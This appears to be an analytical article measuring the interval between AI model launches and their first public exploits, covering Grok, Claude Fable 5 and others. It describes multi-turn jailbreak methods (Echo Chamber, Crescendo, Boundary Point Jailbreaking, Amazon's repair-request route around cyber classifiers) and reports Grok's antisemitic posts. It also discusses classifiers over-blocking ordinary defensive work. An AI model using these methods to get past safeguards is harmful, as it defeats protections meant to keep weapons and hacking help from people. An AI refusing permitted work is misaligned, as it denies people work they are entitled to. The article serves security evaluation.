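The interval could also start when xAI changed Grok's published system prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates this change to the holiday weekend of 4 July. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded an AI education non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that xAI made the change on Monday. eWeek reported several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. If the published line contributed to the antisemitic posts, the interval could be as long as two and a half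 days.

xAI removed that line on Tuesday night, but it wasn't among the three it later blamed. Offensive posts from before 11 pm on Monday would show that the code update can't be the whole explanation. eWeek found that the posts seemed to begin only after the prompt changes, which doesn't settle the matter, because the changes and the code update happened within the same three days.

### What testing an update receives

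xAI said in its statement that it tests a new model before connecting it to the bot on X. It then tests the two together by red-teaming them and trying the system prompt against the range of people who use X. It said it also evaluates changes to the bot before releasing them. The July update evidently passed these checks or bypassed them. Perhaps xAI didn't run the full tests for a change to supporting code, or ran them on a version that lacked the added instructions.

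Grok had also denied the Holocaust after an earlier update on 14 May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. After the July posts, a group of lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether testing before either update had given any warning, in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. If xAI's account of July is right, a review of prompt edits might not have helped, because the extra instructions came from a code change.

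Readers outside the company couldn't have caught it either, because the harmful instructions in July weren't in the published prompt text. They had caught an earlier problem in February 2025, about a week after Grok 3 came out, when users noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could see the instruction because xAI leaves its prompts open on purpose, not because the prompt had leaked. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it and that the company removed it once people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

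After the July failure, xAI tested its fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. It could have run similar tests before every change, including minor ones. Because the problem appeared within hours of ordinary use, even a modest set of tests that included some hateful threads would probably have revealed it.

xAI seems to have relied partly on the public for this. Its statement on 8 July credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. The risk framework that xAI (2025) published in August cites public use of Grok on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions. The current framework, from xAI (2026), promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and allows smaller evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". That leaves room for a prompt change to get little testing, although, as Hansen pointed out, such a change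 can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update.

### Two days to jailbreak Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). NeuralTrust, the security company that would jailbreak GPT-5 a month later, published its result on Friday 11 July. The headlines said 48 hours, but it was probably already Thursday in Barcelona, where NeuralTrust is based, so its researchers may have had less. Press coverage began on 14 July, judging by the articles listed in OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods*.

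NeuralTrust combined two published techniques, its own Echo Chamber and Microsoft's Crescendo. Echo Chamber gets the model to elaborate on harmless-looking suggestions until its own replies make the forbidden subject seem normal. Crescendo then gradually raises the level of detail. Grok 4 blocked the first attempts because they were too direct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. A subtler version nearly succeeded, and two more messages completed the jailbreak.

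The method obtained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail in 67 per cent of attempts, methamphetamine in 50 per cent and a toxin in 30 per cent. NeuralTrust didn't give the number of attempts. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) says only that the researchers worked by hand between 9 and 11 July and started each test in a fresh session. The percentages could come from as few as 15 conversations, with two successes in three attempts, one in two and three in ten. If there were only three attempts at the Molotov cocktail, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent.

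The percentages therefore show that the attack worked more than once, but they are poor evidence that one subject was better protected than another. It's also unclear whether they include the blocked first attempts. NeuralTrust has since revised its page to advertise a product it sells, which monitors whole conversations. Its basic claim is still believable, because both techniques had already worked on other companies' models.

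On its first day, Grok 4 had also searched X for Musk's opinions when asked about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and answered accordingly, users told the press. Later it began to give its surname as Hitler, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Grok 4 has no surname and so searched the web, where it found jokes about the previous week's posts. By 15 July xAI had changed the system prompt to stop both kinds of answer. If the first-day answers count as exploits in the loose sense used for Bing Chat's argument about the date, Grok 4's interval was less than a day.

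### Why gradual conversations get through

A safety check that judges one message at a time can miss a request spread over several. Take the bookshop chatbot that must not give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer could proceed like this:

1. Ask for a list of the characters.
2. Ask which of them had a reason to dislike the victim.
3. Ask where each of those people was on the night of the murder.
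4. Ask which of them no longer appear after the last chapter's arrest.

The user never asks who did it, and someone writing a school essay could reasonably send any of these messages. A filter that scores each message separately might rate them all as harmless, even though the answers together reveal the murderer.

The model's replies help the attacker too. Each helpful answer makes another more likely, just as each emotional reply from Bing Chat made another emotional reply more likely. The attacker can also refer to something the model wrote ("tell me more about your second point") without typing a suspicious word. If the model refuses, the attacker can go back a step, reword the message and try again, which TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025) describes as part of the method.

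A developer can reduce the problem by checking the whole conversation each time, or by checking the answers as well as the questions. This takes more computing power and risks blocking students and novelists whose conversations develop in the same way for innocent reasons. Checking only the latest answer isn't enough if the attacker collects the forbidden information in pieces.

### What xAI measured

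xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The earliest version of its risk framework, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), is dated 20 February 2025, around the time Grok 3 came out, and still had placeholders where the limits on dangerous knowledge should be. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after launch. In it the company acknowledged that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes, and reported that Grok 4 now refused almost all such requests.

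xAI measured this with thousands of harmful requests in six languages. It sent each request plainly, then again with a jailbreak added to either the user's message or the system prompt, and a second model judged whether Grok had refused. It repeated the exercise for later models, though it used a broader set of attacks for Grok 4.5.

| Model and date of report | Answered with no jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak in the user's message | Answered with a jailbreak in the system prompt |
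|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% | 0–1% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 1–2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% for both positions together | 0.73% for both positions together |

These scores are far from NeuralTrust's 30 to 67 per cent. One reason is that the requests in xAI's test were single messages, according to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the same collection of requests, reused from Grok 4. A model could get a perfect score on this test and have no defence against attacks that build gradually over a conversation. xAI had no good excuse for leaving these out, since Microsoft had published Crescendo 15 months before Grok 4's launch.

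The two tests also covered different set-ups. xAI reported that putting its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt greatly improved its results. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, says that the company apparently added instructions against misuse only in late August. NeuralTrust had tested the model in July without a system prompt. So xAI's scores may be accurate for Grok 4 in late August but reveal little about the model that the public got on 9 July.

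The more deliberate version of Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of harmful requests when they came plainly but only 2 per cent when they came with a jailbreak, even though a working jailbreak should raise that figure. The most likely explanation is that xAI used familiar jailbreaks, which made the requests easier for the model to recognise as attacks. Grok 4.5's scores show a smaller drop, though xAI may have used different requests for the two measurements. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows a slight rise.

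Other testers rated Grok 4 less favourably. In *Grok 4*, Microsoft warned customers of its cloud service that the model had scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models sold there. Microsoft published no numbers with the warning, but it had little reason to criticise a model it sells.

### Hours to a claim about Grok 4.5

By July 2026 xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company and called itself SpaceXAI. It released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, mainly for programming and office work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people could use it that day through the company's developer console and two coding tools, though not in the EU. Grok 4.5 wasn't yet in the consumer app or on X.

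The hour of the launch is uncertain. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), published at 10:41 UTC that day, reported that the release was still expected on Thursday, after a beta test. Wheatley's *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) had reported the release by 23:35 UTC (7:35 pm in New York). Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* says that Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced success within hours of the release. Pliny had quickly broken Gemini 3 Pro and has made similar claims about Claude.

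Pliny posted screenshots that appeared to show answers about making drugs and explosives, extracting toxins and writing malicious software. The method combined academic and security-related excuses with gradual steering, so it belonged to the same broad family as NeuralTrust's. Penligent, which publishes on AI security, lists what the screenshots leave out:

- how many attempts Pliny made and how many Grok refused
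- the full conversations and any system prompt
- which product Pliny used, and whether the method worked in the others
- whether the answers were correct

The screenshots are reasonable evidence that somebody got Grok 4.5 to discuss forbidden subjects on its first day. They don't support Pliny's claim that the model never refused. It's also uncertain how widely the post spread beyond Pliny's large following. The interval of a few hours is therefore provisional, unlike the two-day interval for Grok 4, which rests on a written account and press coverage.

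SpaceXAI hadn't published a safety report that outsiders could compare with the claim. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out on 14 July, six days after launch. The card gives the 0.73 per cent figure and says the test included conversations of several messages and recent attacks. As described, the test fixed the most obvious gap in the Grok 4 test. SpaceXAI's next report, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), came sooner. It is dated 12 August, the day SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) appeared, but SpaceXAI corrected several of the card's results five days later.

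Three weeks after Grok 4.5 launched, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provided better evidence about it. Researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and had a program recombine them into new attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked across every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

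The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they understate the cost of starting from nothing. They are more useful for comparing the four models, which all faced the same attacks. They also make Pliny's claim much easier to believe, since some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes.

SpaceXAI found that Grok 4.5 answered 0.73 per cent of requests in its test, while FAR.AI found that it answered more than 75 per cent. Both results could be correct, because SpaceXAI averaged over many attacks and FAR.AI searched for a single good one. Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks, of which one works three times out of four and the others never work. The average success rate is 0.75 per cent, close to SpaceXAI's figure, but an attacker who knows the one good attack will use it every time. The success rate of SpaceXAI's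 best attack would have been more informative than the average, but SpaceXAI didn't publish it.

In the same month, the security company Mindgard found that a prompt used to make ChatGPT draw sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). This doesn't affect the interval for Grok 4.5, because that model produces text and wasn't yet in the consumer app.

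### Weak safeguards or looser rules

xAI plainly doesn't want Grok to refuse everything that ChatGPT refuses, so judging Grok by that standard makes its failures look worse. Musk promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's safeguards as "non-intrusive". Even after the antisemitic posts, xAI told Grok 4 in its published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. A rude or partisan reply that would embarrass OpenAI may be what xAI intended, in which case it isn't an exploit.

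A standard test of harmful answers will score a model lower if its developer permits more of those answers, so Microsoft's warning about Grok 4 isn't enough on its own to tell whether the safeguards failed or xAI's rules were looser.

But xAI clearly treated some outputs as unacceptable. It apologized for the antisemitic posts, so they count as a failure by its own standard, although its decision to make Grok blunt and engaging probably made such a failure more likely. It also told Grok 4 to refuse help with violent crime, with special emphasis on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

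The Molotov cocktail is a harder case. xAI told Grok 4 to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to cause severe harm, and somebody who asks about the history of a weapon in small steps shows no such intent. Grok could therefore have followed the wording of its policy while giving NeuralTrust instructions for making the weapon. If so, the rule was the weakness, because a gradual attack works by hiding intent. This explanation is less convincing for toxins, since xAI says it put separate filters on chemical and biological weapons.

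On dangerous subjects, weak safeguards explain Grok 4.5's vulnerability better than looser rules do. If looser rules were the main explanation, Grok 4.5 would be easier than its rivals to provoke into offensive remarks but about as hard to use for weapons or hacking. FAR.AI tested only dangerous subjects, all of which SpaceXAI says it restricts, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break. FAR.AI also found that other developers already used defences against every type of attack that had worked, so SpaceXAI could have adopted them before launch.

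## Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and published far more evidence about its safeguards than SpaceXAI did for Grok 4.5 a month later. On 10 June, a jailbreaker claimed success. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls because of a different jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

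Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in important software. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the underlying model wrote a working attack in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest Claude model available to the public. Fully removing Fable 5's safeguards would therefore be more serious than getting a recipe for a Molotov cocktail, because it would give the user abilities that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

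| Date in 2026, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 10 June | Pliny claims to have jailbroken it |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about his researchers' jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control order |
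| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Blocking more than necessary

Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but for cyberattacks it relied heavily on separate safety classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a process that works roughly as follows:

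1. A probe screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second language model, which takes the probe's verdict into account and decides whether to block it.
3. If the system blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

Reading the activations should make some disguises less effective. A request in code or verse may contain no suspicious words, but the model still has to work out its meaning before it can help, and the probe may detect that meaning.

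The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Suppose the bookshop from the first section uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from revealing who committed the murder. If the classifier blocks only questions about the murderer, it will miss some cleverly worded ones. The bookshop could instead block every question about the last three chapters, even their page count. A customer who tricks the chatbot into giving the page count has beaten the classifier but still doesn't know who the murderer is.

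Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it gets the user into the margin but no further. Anthropic considers it less serious than a narrow jailbreak that produces something harmful, and even less serious compared with a universal one.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that at least 95 per cent of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. But computer security professionals probably ran into the classifiers far more often than that overall figure suggests. On launch day they joked about Fable 5 refusing basic defensive tasks, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

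### What testers had found by launch day

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Its head of product management for research told Fortune that confidence in them was largely why the company was releasing the model now (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)). The system card gives the main results for cyberattacks:

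| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws; later, sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bounty on Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
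| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5 per cent of tasks, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | Exploited a Firefox flaw and did some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
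| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent its second five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK institute had developed in February. The attacker distorts forbidden requests with random noise until some get through, uses the share that succeed as a score, and improves the attack while removing the noise. The score lets the attacker measure progress even though the developer doesn't reveal how close a blocked request came to getting through. Against these safeguards, the method had some success with single questions but made only limited progress on longer tasks.

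On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that internal teams, private companies, the US government and the UK institute had spent "thousands of hours" attacking Fable 5's safeguards. This claim is hard to check against the system card. The largest block of hours in the card comes from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The card's section on these tests also doesn't identify any testing by the US government, though the unnamed partner it mentions could be a government body.

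Anthropic also acknowledged that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or go back a step after being blocked, which attackers often do in gradual jailbreaks. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, so its 5 per cent result is probably better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

The most worrying result came from the UK institute, whose testers needed only hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws and were still extending the attack when Fable 5 launched. CNAS notes that in April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, which makes Fable 5 look stronger. But the institute warned against such comparisons because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks that the model carries out with software tools.

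When Anthropic had the model try to write attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The classifiers could therefore be very reliable against long attacks and still miss an attack that finishes in a few messages.

So a narrow jailbreak soon after launch was consistent with what Anthropic had published. The company had written that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. The lack of a universal jailbreak did not rule out narrow ones, and testers had already found several.

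### Pliny's claim on 10 June

Pliny, who made similar claims about Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5, announced on 10 June that Fable 5 was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the screenshots appeared to show useful answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny said the method used several AI agents to prompt the model.

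Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. (Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers after the classifiers were triggered, though Anthropic didn't say so.) Anthropic's main argument was that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that this doesn't stop the separate classifiers from working.

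That argument is fair for the most dangerous subjects. But Anthropic had also trained the model to refuse, and people have called getting past a trained refusal jailbreaking since ChatGPT's first week. Anthropic itself used the word more broadly three weeks later, when it wrote that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were minor. If some of the screenshots really came from Fable 5, the first exploit came one calendar day after launch and was probably minor. As with Grok 4.5, outsiders have only the screenshots as evidence.

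### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way around its cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed these events in *The week that changed AI* from interviews with people on various sides. Their sources said Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. S&P Global reported that when a member of Congress later asked a Commerce Department official about a press report on Jassy, the official declined to confirm or deny it.

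At least five other companies were also calling, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call in which the company was given 90 minutes and told of a national security threat, without an explanation of the threat.

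The order that followed required government permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreigner in the United States use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, although the order didn't tell it to shut anything down.

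The public learned of Amazon's jailbreak from Anthropic's statement and the press that night, three days after launch. The researchers had reported it privately, although most jailbreakers post their results publicly. Their report still affected the product far more than Pliny's post did.

### Did the jailbreak unlock anything dangerous?

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Anthropic showed her the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether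 the repairs work. Anthropic says the model identified a number of flaws this way and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government worried that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

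Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked no special capability. When it gave the same code to weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. At least eight models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were easy, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the researchers had used known and planted flaws, which other models could be expected to find. A more important test would use the technique on much harder code, to see whether asking Fable 5 to repair it also leads the model to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic would be right if Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, but a result close to Mythos 5's would mean the government had a real reason to worry. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities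 unique to Mythos, but neither its posts nor Moussouris's article describes such a test.

Anthropic's own rules also make the single exploit awkward to dismiss. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block
- high-risk uses that also have defensive value, such as writing exploits, which they should block for now
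- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can find, which they often block as part of the safety margin
- benign uses, such as repairing known flaws, which they should allow

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the last two groups. Code that demonstrates an exploit looks like the second, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written it. Moussouris would call it a test of whether a repair works, and the same file may well fit both descriptions. Defenders and attackers often need the same code, so a classifier can't use the code alone to determine which of them requested it.

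### Critics of the government and of Anthropic

Moussouris called the order misguided and thought nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She told *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic wasn't paying her, though it did choose to show her the paper. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter making a similar case, and wrote that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do the same things. The signatories add less evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris mentions that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper.

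Others objected to how the government had acted. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress hadn't designed for publicly available AI systems. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, wanted a transparent process and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. The government and Anthropic had already fought over military use of Claude. Herrera and Nolan also cite *Washington Post* reporting that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched, partly because Anthropic had expanded the list of Mythos partners. Amazon's finding may therefore have prompted a decision that the government was already close to making.

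Some critics of Anthropic also thought the order was wrong. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, accused the company of burying hard truths in careful political language when it announced the model's return. Stamos, quoted in the post *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, read the announcement as a polite way of saying that the order had been unnecessary and that American models would now become less useful for defence. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, agreed with much of this but thought Stamos exaggerated the consequences.

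Nicola Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory in Turin, challenged Anthropic's confidence more directly. Franco (2026) used automated attacks to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of jailbreak. Three other models had to confirm each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". But the requests spanned ten categories of harm, and many presumably fell outside the subjects that Fable 5's special classifiers cover.

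### More than 99 per cent, at a price

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time and that the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

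The figure applies to one technique, and a reworded version might succeed more often, as Shen and colleagues found when they changed a few words in old ChatGPT jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which then go to Opus 4.8, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) also reported. This is unsurprising, since debugging consists largely of asking a model to repair code.

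Anthropic didn't publish the rate of false alarms, but even a low rate can mean that most blocked requests are innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million coding requests are attempts at misuse, and that a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 innocent requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it stopped. Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Moussouris complained in July about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while flaws accumulate.

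### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

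An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it. No official score for any Fable 5 jailbreak is known, so the assessments of Amazon's finding in this table are only an illustration:

| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
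|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None, if Anthropic's tests settle the matter |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Low to middling: several manual steps |
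| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | High: it is an ordinary request that the press has since described |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, however easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks gets that rating. An assessor who accepted the government's view would give it some capability gain. The other axes would then count, and the high score for discoverability would raise the level.

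The scale therefore doesn't resolve the argument about Amazon's finding, because someone still has to make the choices in dispute: which models to compare with and how hard the test should be. A jailbreak's score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

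Anthropic stands to benefit from a scale that rates this jailbreak so low. But CNAS had proposed four similar axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and it also treated abilities already available elsewhere as less severe. Its depth axis, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, separates jailbreaks that work for a single question from those that work through a long task. That distinction mattered in the UK institute's tests.

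### System prompts stop being secrets

Along with the screenshots, Pliny posted what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, including instructions on its personality, its tone and when to refuse. Microsoft had tried to keep Bing Chat's prompt secret in 2023, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to prevent leaks. The company doesn't regard such leaks as a cybersecurity risk, and its post on the severity scale puts them out of scope.

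Even a genuine copy of the prompts therefore wouldn't count as an exploit here. Publishing them does little to weaken Anthropic's protections, because the classifiers covering the most dangerous subjects run separately from the model, and a user who has read every instruction still has to get past them. It also lets outsiders compare a supposed leak with the official text.

### Universal jailbreak claims after the return

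Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. On 24 July, 45 days after launch, Pliny claimed to have one but did not release the method. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 26 of those days. Without the method, outsiders couldn't check how many subjects the jailbreak covered or whether it got past the classifiers. Anthropic had rejected the 10 June claim on the grounds that the earlier jailbreak did not get past them.

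In late July, *WIRED* reported on a jailbreaking tool that reportedly worked across several companies' models. Such a tool could matter more than a jailbreak of one model because its owner could have an attack ready before the next launch. But FAR.AI's automated search from the same period found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These accounts could all be correct if a skilled person can find attacks that FAR.AI's program can't, or if Pliny meant something weaker by "universal" than FAR.AI did.

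Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and adjusted its safety interventions. As in June, the public version had extra safeguards, and vetted partners had a Mythos version. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The interval between launch and exploitation is measured separately for each release, so a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 in July counts against either release only if it also works on that release's safeguards.

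## How the intervals compare and what they measure

The cases cover eleven launches over ten years, counting the July 2025 change to Grok's instructions as a separate launch. A question mark means the evidence leaves a date or interval uncertain.

| System and launch | First public exploit | Interval | Kind of exploit | Skill needed | What users obtained | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
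| Tay, 23 March 2016 | 23 March | Under 16 hours | Offensive output | Little | Racist and sexist posts | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 30 November | Hours? | Jailbreak | Little | Answers it was trained to refuse | Other users and the press |
| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | 8 or 9 February? | 1 to 2½ days | System-prompt leak | Knowing a published technique | Its codename and rules | Microsoft |
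| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | 10 to 12 February? | 3 to 5 days? At most 9 | Offensive output | Little or none | Insults, threats, a declaration of love | Microsoft |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 16 March | About 2 days | Jailbreak | A day's work by a practised amateur | An explanation of hacking | Nobody formally |
| Gemini images, 1 February 2024? | By 22 February? | At most 21 days | Unintended output | None | False historical pictures | Google |
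| Grok on X, updated 7 July 2025 | 8 July | About 16 hours at most | Offensive output | Little or none | Antisemitic posts | xAI |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 11 July | 2 days or less | Jailbreak | Specialist | Instructions for a firebomb, a drug and a toxin | Only the finder |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8 August | 1 calendar day | Jailbreak | Specialist, with attacks ready | Instructions for a firebomb | Two companies separately; OpenAI didn't dispute it |
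| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | By 12 August? | At most 5 days? | System-prompt leak | Unknown | A supposed system prompt | Nobody |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Undated | 1 or 2 days? | Jailbreak | Expert | Unknown | Nobody |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 10 June | 1 calendar day? | Jailbreak | Expert, using AI agents | Answers on hacking and chemistry | Nobody; Anthropic disputes it |
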